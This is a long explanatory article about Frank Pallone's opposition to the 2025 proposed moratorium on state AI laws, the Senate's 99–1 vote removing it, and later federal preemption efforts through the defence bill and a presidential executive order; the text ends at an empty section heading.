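# Frank Pallone on the Senate's removal of the AI moratorium and later attempts to override state AI laws

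## Frank Pallone and the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws

Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is the ranking member of the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which means he leads the minority party there. In May 2025 the committee's Republican majority proposed to bar the states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. Pallone tried to delete the proposal in committee but failed. The House passed it by a single vote, and the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99–1. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress revived the idea before the end of the year.

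Pallone entered the House in 1988 and chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 2019 until Republicans took the majority in January 2023. The committee claims the "broadest jurisdiction of any congressional authorizing committee". Authorizing committees write the laws behind federal programmes rather than the bills that fund them. Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection, privacy and communications, so a federal law on what AI companies owe their customers would normally start there. In the Congress elected in 2024, Republicans held 30 of its seats and Democrats 24, so Pallone could force votes but could not win one on party lines.

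Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Keith (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that they were preparing to take over the Energy and Commerce Committee. In July, Siegel (2026) had described Pallone as the committee's "potential next chair" in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*. The choice of chair becomes formal only when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

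### Floor, ceiling and moratorium

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* describes two forms. Preemption is express when a statute contains a clause displacing state law, and implied when a federal law's structure and purpose show that Congress intended to displace it. The 2025 proposal used express preemption.

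How much state law survives depends on how Congress writes the clause. A federal floor is a national minimum standard that states may exceed with stricter laws. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set tougher pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. Drafters create a floor by adding a savings clause, which preserves stricter state requirements (Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, 2022). A federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. A moratorium like the one the House passed suspends state law for a period without putting a federal rule in its place.

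The choice would matter for a hypothetical state law on chatbots. The law requires every company to tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are talking to a chatbot, and imposes a civil fine of $1,000 for each failure.

Under a floor, Congress might require companies to admit to using a chatbot whenever a customer asks. The state's law is stricter, so it would remain in force, and customers in that state would still get the notice without asking. Under a ceiling, Congress would impose the same duty and forbid states to require anything stricter. The state's law would be overridden and customers would have to ask, but a company that lied to them would break federal law. Under a moratorium, the state's law would stay on the books, but the state could not collect the fine. Congress would not have created a duty to answer truthfully either, so customers would have only whatever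 protection the general law against deception gives them.

The example is close to real legislation. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, listed a Utah law, in force since May 2024, among those the moratorium would have stopped. It requires certain businesses to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI, and all others to disclose it when the consumer asks. (Maria Cantwell, of Washington, was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.)

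### The routes through Congress and around it

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package that became law on 4 July 2025 without the moratorium. Most contested legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Republicans then held 53 seats. The Act was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority.

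The shortcut is subject to the Byrd Rule, which bars provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on them is "merely incidental" to some other policy. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, warned that Democratic senators could challenge the moratorium under this rule, and that if they succeeded, Republicans would need at least seven Democratic votes to overturn the ruling. The section containing the moratorium also included $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernise federal computer systems with AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a leader of the House's AI task force, argued that the moratorium would "safeguard" that spending. The connection is thin, since a state rule about labelling chatbots has little effect on a federal department's software budget.

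The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme is a $42 billion federal programme that gives states money to build high-speed internet networks. It later became a way to put pressure on states with AI laws. Because Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act, or defence bill, every year, members often attach unrelated measures to it. By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering using the bill to preempt state AI laws, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Center for American Progress, 2025).

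The last is an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Trump signed one on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The following month, the Department of Justice set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal rules.

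### What the House clause provided

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee, released the text on Sunday 11 May 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). Under the committee's version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* (2025), no state or local government "may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from the date of enactment. Because the ban covered only enforcement, states could have kept their AI laws and even passed new ones, though Cantwell thought they were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce.

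The proposal defined its terms broadly. An automated decision system was any computational process derived from AI, statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and materially influenced or replaced human decisions. This would have included a tenant-screening system that calculated scores with ordinary statistics.

The exceptions were narrower than they look at first reading. In the version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* that the House passed, a state could go on enforcing a law that met these conditions:

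1. The law's primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning so as to speed its adoption.
2. The law placed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability, for instance), unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI.
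3. The law charged no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

These conditions are joined by "and". Read literally, a law had to satisfy all of them, and hardly any consumer protection statute has promoting AI as its primary purpose. Inside Global Tech nonetheless summarised the similar exceptions in the committee's version as alternatives. Obernolte, too, told a hearing on 21 May that states would remain "free" to use consumer protection laws that do not single out AI. He may have been right for another reason, which is that a general law against fraud arguably does not regulate AI and so falls outside the ban. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* interpreted the ban as one on laws that specifically target AI. But courts would have had to settle the point, and a company resisting a state lawsuit could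 have cited the drafting in its defence.

Republicans changed the clause between the committee and the House floor. The new wording covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and it let states enforce any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. As Cantwell read the provision, a state could still prosecute someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake (a realistic fake image or video made with AI), but the person depicted would lose the right to sue under state laws on such deepfakes. Either version would have blocked the invented chatbot law, which carried a civil fine.

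Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium from the bill before the final vote, but the House Rules Committee rejected the attempt. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025.

### Pallone's amendment and his statement of 4 June

Pallone had offered his own amendment the week before, which S&P Global reported would have removed the moratorium from the bill entirely. He offered it during the Energy and Commerce Committee's markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The markup began on the afternoon of 13 May and lasted 26 hours. The amendment failed early on 14 May in a 24–29 party-line vote.

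Pallone called the moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. He said Republicans had "refused", at the tech industry's request, to move a bipartisan comprehensive privacy bill in 2024, and now wanted to leave the states "powerless" against threats from AI as well. A week later, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the same committee, used a similar phrase, "an unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry", in a statement published by House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025).

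Obernolte gave a different account of 2024. He blamed state legislatures, which he said had resisted a federal privacy law because they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks", and he drew the opposite lesson from Pallone, that Congress needed a moratorium to keep the same thing from happening with AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the failure of recent privacy bills to disagreement over preemption. That explanation is compatible with some of what each man said, since companies can press for preemption while states resist it, but it makes the collapse look less like a simple refusal than Pallone suggested.

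His other premise, that no federal rule was ready, met little resistance. Guthrie said at the markup that Congress had to do "our work" on a single national standard, and added, "I'm not saying we have." Obernolte said the moratorium would apply only until Congress passed its own preemptive law, according to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), a summary of the session. But the clause did not require Congress to pass such a law within ten years, or at all. Republicans argued that a patchwork of state laws would hurt small companies most, and that this harm justified suspending state laws before Congress passed a federal one.

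Democrats also disagreed about preemption in ways that the vote on the amendment did not show. Scott Peters of California thought preemption might be appropriate for AI but objected to the length of the ban, while Doris Matsui, also of California, opposed preemption outright. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had expressed support for a moratorium of two to four years. In his reported remarks at the markup, Pallone attacked this moratorium but did not say whether he would accept a ban on stricter state laws in exchange for strong federal rules.

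Pallone set out his case more fully on 4 June, at a subcommittee hearing on AI in communications. In his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025), he argued that some states had adopted basic protections while Congress was still holding hearings, and that House Republicans, "instead of learning from what the states are doing", had voted to stop them. He said Republicans would block laws requiring companies to disclose their use of AI, laws against deepfakes in elections, and laws protecting consumers when companies use AI in health care, education, housing and employment, "with absolutely no national bill ready to go". He called the provision "a giant gift to Big Tech" and asked for "strong federal legislation" instead.

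Pallone cited no particular statute, but several laws on Cantwell's list fit his description. They include Utah's disclosure law, laws in Arizona, Montana and Washington that impose civil penalties or allow lawsuits over election deepfakes, and bans on rent-setting algorithms in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis. A New York law also requires state agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in personnel decisions. The list contains no separate law on health care or education, but it has the privacy laws of 17 states, including New Jersey, that let people opt out of automated profiling, which can extend to predictions about their health.

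Pallone overstated his case in two ways. He spoke of laws "on the books right now that are protecting consumers", but some of the most ambitious had not yet taken effect. Two California transparency laws were due to begin in January 2026 and Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in February. He also left out the exception for criminal penalties, which the House had added two weeks earlier and which would have spared some of the deepfake laws. His main objection still holds, because the civil laws would have gone unenforced and no federal law would have replaced them. His charge that the moratorium was a gift to Big Tech is harder to assess. The moratorium would have freed both large and small companies from many state duties, and Pallone offered no evidence about which would have gained more.

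In the statement, Pallone acknowledged that AI could make communications networks more resilient in a disaster, and he complained that the Trump administration was holding up the fibre-optic lines that AI depends on. He urged it to let BEAD "move forward as intended", with the states building the networks. The next day Senate Republicans released their own text of the moratorium, which made a state's BEAD money conditional on not enforcing its AI laws.

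## The Senate's 99–1 vote and Pallone's response

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House's ban was likely to violate the Byrd Rule in the Senate, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it. His text of 5 June made certain federal broadband money available only to states that left their AI laws unenforced for ten years. The clause now set terms for federal spending, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that it complied with the Byrd Rule. Inside Privacy, another blog of the law firm Covington, noted that Cruz also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

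Senators and reporters disagreed about how much money a state would risk by regulating AI. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the first text covered $500 million that the bill would add to BEAD. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version would only have kept states that regulate AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. But in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's office said that revised wording released on 25 June still held BEAD's full $42 billion "hostage". Split evenly among fifty states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a large state could easily forgo, while $42 billion is $840 million each, which few governors would give up to keep an AI law.

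States were already waiting for BEAD money when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued new guidance, two days after Pallone urged the administration to let the program go ahead. Cantwell said the guidance delayed the program further, and she called the guidance and the moratorium together a "one-two punch".

Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws was slowing American companies in competing with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Cruz in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. But Cruz's change of method did not win over the states. Legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium, as did 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old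 son to kill himself, wrote that it would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate and planned an amendment to delete it. Her state's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry had championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that she and Cruz announced a deal on Sunday 29 June and that she dropped her amendment. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the link to broadband money would stay.

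Critics thought one phrase in the new text undid much of this. They said a state could still lose its AI rules if the rules placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If a state required companies to stop their chatbots from discussing methods of suicide with children, the law would apply only to companies with chatbots. One of them could then argue that it burdened AI disproportionately, even though its whole purpose was to protect children. A court might have rejected the argument, but the state would still have had to defend the law in court.

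The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected the compromise to cause so much litigation that it would create a different kind of patchwork from the one it was meant to spare companies. The Consumer Federation of America went further in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025), calling the compromise worse for the public than the original. The R Street Institute defended it in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, partly because the new language made clearer which laws were exempt.

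Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, less than 24 hours after making it. She cited "problems with the language" and said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's online safety and privacy, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. So she objected to Cruz's plan to block state laws before Congress had passed those protections, but accepted that federal law might displace state law later.

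### The vote of 1 July

Blackburn joined Cantwell, Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey and Maine Republican Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes.

Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium. He had withdrawn the compromise after Blackburn withdrew her support, and he acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". The near-unanimous vote spared Republican senators the public choice that a close vote would have forced between the president, who according to Cruz had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and the governors of their own party. Cruz had not changed his mind about the policy, and he blamed the defeat on "outside interests". Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill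 after complaints from states*, reported that his list of opponents included China and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, but left out the many Republican officials who had objected.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He opposed the budget bill as a whole, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain his vote.

The margin makes the result look more certain than it was. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) credited a "small rebellion" among Republicans, and the number of known opponents supports this. All 47 senators on the Democratic side opposed the moratorium, and Andrews counted four Republicans who had spoken against it from the beginning. Together they made 51, just enough to delete the provision. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and the other three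 had still opposed the moratorium, the vote could have been 50 to 50, and a tied amendment fails. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" with her support. On these numbers it might have passed, but only with the vice president's vote.

### Pallone's response

There is no known statement by Pallone about the 99–1 vote from 1 to 4 July, though he may have commented on social media. He did speak against the rest of the bill, which the Senate passed later on 1 July when Vice President J.D. Vance broke a 50–50 tie. On the Capitol steps the next day he called it "the cruelest bill I've ever seen in my tenure", according to Insider NJ's *Pallone Leads the House Battle Against Trump's Cruel Budget Bill*. His written statement estimated that 363,000 people in New Jersey would lose their health care, and also discussed Planned Parenthood, drug companies and clean energy. He did not mention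 AI in that statement or in his House floor remarks early on 3 July, which are printed in House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone* (2025). In the floor remarks he spoke of 17 million people losing health care and of rising energy bills.

The most likely explanation is that the moratorium was out of the bill while the health care cuts were still in it, and Energy and Commerce is the House committee that handles Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Pallone had tried to delete the moratorium himself in May, so he almost certainly cared about its removal. But there is no basis for saying why he thought the Senate acted.

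The House passed the final bill by 218 to 214 on 3 July, and the Congressional Record (2025) lists Pallone among the noes. Every other House Democrat also voted no, as did two Republicans, Brian Fitzpatrick and Thomas Massie. Democrats opposed much else in the bill, so it is unsurprising that removing the moratorium won none of their votes, and Pallone's vote does not show how he viewed the removal.

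Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the House members who had said they would not support the final bill if it contained the AI moratorium. She voted for the bill after the moratorium was removed. It passed with 218 votes, and if two of those members had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the bill would have failed. House Republican leaders therefore had good reason not to put the moratorium back.

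### "In any way for an entire decade"

Pallone raised the moratorium again on 18 November 2025, at a hearing on AI chatbots. He said Republicans had tried earlier that year to prevent states from regulating AI "in any way for an entire decade".

Pallone was right that the moratorium would have lasted ten years. Both the version the House passed and the provision the Senate deleted had that term. A proposed five-year version never came to a vote.

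Pallone's phrase "in any way" is harder to defend. Under Cruz's text, a state could have regulated AI as it liked if it gave up the money. The House text barred only enforcement and exempted provisions with criminal penalties. Pallone had been more exact in June, when he said the moratorium would "block enforcement" of existing laws, according to Telecompetitor.

Obernolte defended the House text by saying that consumer protection laws not aimed at AI would survive. The 40 attorneys general had warned otherwise, but he replied in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* that the drafters had deliberately exempted such laws, and he called that part of the attorneys general's argument "spurious". The clause was awkwardly drafted, and even if courts had accepted his reading, it would have saved only some of what the states were doing.

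If a company's chatbot tells a customer that it is a human employee, an attorney general could sue the company for deception under the same law that applies to a dishonest telephone salesman. On Obernolte's reading, the moratorium would not have interfered. If the chatbot never raises the subject and the customer never asks, a court may well find no deception. The hypothetical state law requiring a notice at the start of every conversation would cover that case, but the state could not have enforced it under the moratorium because it targets AI. Obernolte's exemption therefore protected states' power to punish companies for lying to customers, but not their power to require disclosures in advance.

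Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a broader version of this objection at the House hearing on 21 May. She testified that traditional consumer protection law could not deal with every harm specific to AI, and called for "bright-line" rules. She cited Amazon's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, which had accused the company of indefinitely keeping recordings of children's voices from its Alexa speakers. Amazon had justified keeping the recordings on the grounds that they were valuable for developing AI.

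The example also gives Obernolte some support, because an older law covered the conduct. The government brought the case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that long predates modern chatbots and does not single out AI. But Congress had to write that law specifically to protect children's data, and it is not a general ban on deception. An equally specific state law on AI would have conflicted with the moratorium.

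Pallone's phrase is therefore somewhat exaggerated. Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing most civil rules written specifically for AI, and the House voted to do so outright. Pallone also left out that Cruz had been willing to exempt laws on children's online safety, which was relevant because the hearing partly concerned chatbots that endanger minors. However, Cruz withdrew that offer before the Senate could vote on it, and the burden test might have left the exemption with little effect.

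### What the vote settled

After the vote, states could keep enforcing their AI laws. Reason counted nearly 100 of these laws, with nearly 1,000 more pending.

The senators' position on preemption is less clear. Cantwell said that they had come together to declare that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", and Sanders called the result "a monumental win" for Republican governors. On this view, the Senate rejected the principle of overriding the states. The breadth of the opposition supports this reading, since Republican governors had no partisan reason to embarrass the president in the week of his most important vote.

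The senators' own explanations better support the narrower reading of the vote. The 99 included Cruz, who still wanted a moratorium, and Blackburn, who wanted federal laws to come first. Even Cantwell said that the vote would allow senators to work together on a new national framework, and she did not say whether the framework should leave room for stricter state laws. The roll call shows that Republican leaders lacked the votes for this text in this bill, but not how many of the 99 would have accepted a federal ceiling with real protections.

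Guthrie, whose committee had produced the moratorium, said after the vote that House Republicans would keep working on it and that "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end". Inside Privacy wrote that the bipartisan resistance made another pause doubtful but that Congress could still attempt one in a different bill that year. By November, Pallone was also warning that Republican leaders might try again "very soon". Outside reconciliation, they would need votes from some Senate Democrats, and none had voted to keep the moratorium.

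## Pallone on the defence bill and the executive order of late 2025

### The defence bill attempt

Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, led the search for another bill. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reported that by 18 November 2025 he was trying to add preemption to the defence bill (the NDAA), which Congress expected to finish within weeks. President Trump backed the idea on social media that day. He demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and, Quartz reported, told lawmakers to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

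Preemption would have been hard to vote against in the defence bill, because members who wanted to stop it would also have had to oppose the year's main military legislation. But Scalise started late, when both chambers had already passed versions of the bill without preemption. He had also published no text, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, so members could not tell whether he wanted another ten-year moratorium or a permanent ban, or whether any federal protections would come with it.

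On 26 November, Doris Matsui and about 80 other House Democrats objected in a letter to the leaders of both chambers (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025). They argued that the Senate had already rejected the idea 99–1, and that reviving it in a must-pass bill would avoid public debate and the normal committee process. Yvette Clarke of New York and 43 colleagues wrote separately to the leaders of the armed services committees, saying that state laws were consumers' "only recourse" until Congress acted comprehensively (Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, release of 3 December 2025). That goes too far, since the federal ban on deceptive business practices also applies to AI companies.

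Pallone signed neither letter. This is weak evidence that he disagreed with them, because he had criticised the attempt in committee on 18 November and signed a separate letter about broadband money with Matsui and Clarke on 25 November. But the arguments in the two letters he did not sign should be attributed only to the members who signed them.

On 2 December, the day before Clarke's release, Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defence bill. He told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that Republicans were "still looking at other places", Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had opposed him, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Insurance Journal called the outcome the technology companies' second defeat of the year.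 Negotiators published the defence bill without the provision on 7 December, and early the next morning Trump announced that he would sign an executive order instead, StateScoop reported.

### Pallone's statements of 18 November and 2 December

Pallone spoke at the chatbot hearing on the same day as Trump's post. His prepared text closely matches the transcript, Rev's *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, until the end. In both, he said there was "no reason for Congress to stop states from regulating the harms of AI" when it had "not yet passed a similar law". When he spoke, he added that he had been "very much opposed" to the moratorium and that the plan to try again was "very unfortunate". He did not name the defence bill in either version. In *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws*, Miller (2025) connected his remarks to the reports about the bill.

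In his spoken remarks, he added an argument that was not in the prepared text. He said Congress often looks at what the states have done when it decides on federal rules, and he called the states "the laboratories for guardrails". In the prepared text, he defended state action only for as long as Congress has not acted. In the spoken version, he also presented state laws as experiments useful to Congress, a point close to his complaint in June that Republicans were not learning from the states. He did not explain in either version what should happen to the state laws once Congress passes its own.

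On 2 December the committee considered 19 bills on children's safety online. Pallone asked members to "resist efforts to preempt existing protections", and to let states respond to new technologies "like AI chatbots" and enforce their existing child safety and privacy laws. This went further than his November statement, because he wanted state laws left alone even though Congress now had federal bills before it. He did not mention the defence bill. Most of his statement was about data privacy, which he said none of the 19 bills dealt with comprehensively.

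### The argument and the case for one national rule

The argument in Pallone's November statement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI chatbots are already doing harm. Some users have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, chatbots have engaged with minors using sexual content, and companies keep personal data from conversations that many users believe are private.
2. Congress has passed no law comparable to what the states are doing.
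3. States can put safeguards in place now.
4. Congress should therefore not stop them.

The conclusion also depends on Pallone's unstated assumption that the state laws do more good than harm. Much of the case for one national rule is an attack on that assumption.

Nobody at the hearing disputed that chatbots had done harm. Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, described the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist, testified that in a recent safety test AI companions responded appropriately to teenagers' mental health emergencies only 22% of the time, compared with 83% for general-purpose chatbots. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, cited OpenAI's report that more than a million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicide planning. That figure indicates how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not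 how many of them it harmed. Pallone said only that chatbots "may have enabled or even encouraged" suicidal behaviour.

A critic can accept all of this and still argue that new laws are unnecessary because existing law may already cover the harm. Attorney General Todd Blanche took this position in September 2026, as Charles reported in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (2026). His position gained some support the following month, when eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits against OpenAI under general laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*).

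Pallone did not answer this objection directly. His complaint that chatbot companies are not open about how they store and reuse data is a partial reply, since laws against deception rarely require disclosure. The lawsuits also came after the alleged harm and depend on what OpenAI told the public. A company that had promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue on those grounds. The objection therefore applies better to dishonest marketing than to product design.

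Pallone was right that Congress had passed no comparable law on chatbots. Trump argues that heavy regulation is dangerous whichever government imposes it, because without a single standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". If he is right, the lack of strict federal rules is an advantage, and states that impose their own do harm. Pallone did not respond to this argument in either statement. Matsui and her colleagues did, writing that clear rules encourage innovation by giving people confidence in the technology.

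Neither side quantified the effect, which surely depends on the law. A state law requiring developers to test their most powerful models for months before release could delay American companies, but one requiring companies to tell teenagers that a chatbot is not a person seems unlikely to help China.

Another difficulty with the premise that states can act now is that a large state's law can reach well beyond its borders. Developers generally sell the same AI model throughout the country. If California requires them to test it in a certain way, they may find it cheaper to do so for every customer than to maintain a separate product for California. People in Texas would then live with a rule made by legislators they did not elect. Trump complained in his order that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

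Pallone's remark about laboratories does not answer this objection, which may even weaken it. Congress learns less from an experiment in California if companies apply the Californian rule everywhere, because no other state is left for comparison. Laws that companies can apply by location, such as a notice shown only to customers in one state, largely avoid this problem. Companies do not always resent a large state's lead. Matsui and her colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had endorsed California's 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI models, and that OpenAI had welcomed it as a path towards "harmonization with the federal government". OpenAI was praising a step towards a national rule, however, which does not mean it was content with fifty state ones.

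Republicans most often objected to the cost of complying with state AI laws. Trump wrote on 8 December that nobody could expect a company to seek "50 Approvals" whenever it wanted to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025). A law that only requires a notice or imposes a penalty doesn't require approval, but complying with many states' laws is still a burden, and it falls hardest on small companies because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose that following the rules of fifty states costs a chatbot company $500,000 a year in legal and engineering work. A company with 50 million users pays one cent per user, while a start-up with 50,000 users pays $10.

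The cost of complying with fifty sets of rules also depends on whether they conflict. If one state requires a notice at the start of a conversation and another requires it every hour, a company can satisfy both by following the stricter rule everywhere. But no single product can satisfy both states if one requires companies to keep conversations for inspection and the other requires them to delete the same conversations.

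Developments in 2026 suggest that the first kind of difference may be more common, at least for chatbots. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all passed chatbot laws that year, and that many of the states acting on chatbots want the same things, such as disclosure, limits on what chatbots can do with minors and parental controls.

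Pallone did not discuss the cost of complying with many state laws in either statement, which is the largest gap in his argument. That cost is a serious argument for a federal law that protects people and replaces the state rules, and nothing Pallone said on 18 November rules out such a law. It does not justify the moratorium, which would have removed the burden by removing the protections.

### What the executive order could do

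Trump signed the order on 11 December. Pallone spoke about the children's bills that day but made no known statement about the order. Other Democrats attacked it at once. Zoe Lofgren of California called it "not lawful" and said Trump should work with Congress on a federal standard, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025). Lieu objected in *Rep Lieu Statement on Trump's Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI* (2025) that an executive order "cannot create law and cannot preempt state authority".

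Ted Lieu, also a California Democrat, was right about what an order can do by itself. Federal statutes can displace state law, and so can regulations that agencies issue with authority from Congress, but an executive order binds only officials who work for the president. The lawyers VanDruff and Gorecki wrote in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that the order "does not itself preempt state laws", and the law firm ZwillGen explained in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that those laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. Trump could only tell federal officials to use the powers they already had, and the order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains several such instructions.

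Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, and the Justice Department set it up with a memo of 9 January, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported. The Institute for Law & AI expected the task force to argue that state AI laws violate the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. It also expected the task force to argue that existing federal regulations already preempt the state laws. This second argument is harder for the government to make because there are no federal AI rules for a state law to conflict with, a gap that Pallone complained about.

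Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination was the first main target. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it, but Colorado replaced the law on 14 May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have added to the pressure to replace the law, but Governor Jared Polis had himself supported a federal moratorium, so the change cannot be attributed to the order alone.

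In August the Justice Department also supported xAI in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, AI that makes fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The White House had said it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. The order exempts child safety laws only from the legislation that Trump asked his advisers to draft, so the exemption does not bind the task force.

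The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs". It is unclear whether the department did so. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to wait for the list before considering whether to override conflicting state laws with a national disclosure standard for AI models.

The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state AI laws. A state might, for example, require an employer to adjust software that ranks job applicants because it disadvantages women. Under the administration's theory, the adjusted ranking may be less truthful, so giving it to the employer would be deceptive and the state law would conflict with the federal ban. This theory assumes that the original ranking was accurate, which is often disputed.

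The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July, more than three months late, and gave Colorado's law as an example. But Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

Trump's advisers produced the legislative framework on 20 March, and Congress had not turned it into law by the end of November. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans.

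### Pallone's objection to the BEAD conditions

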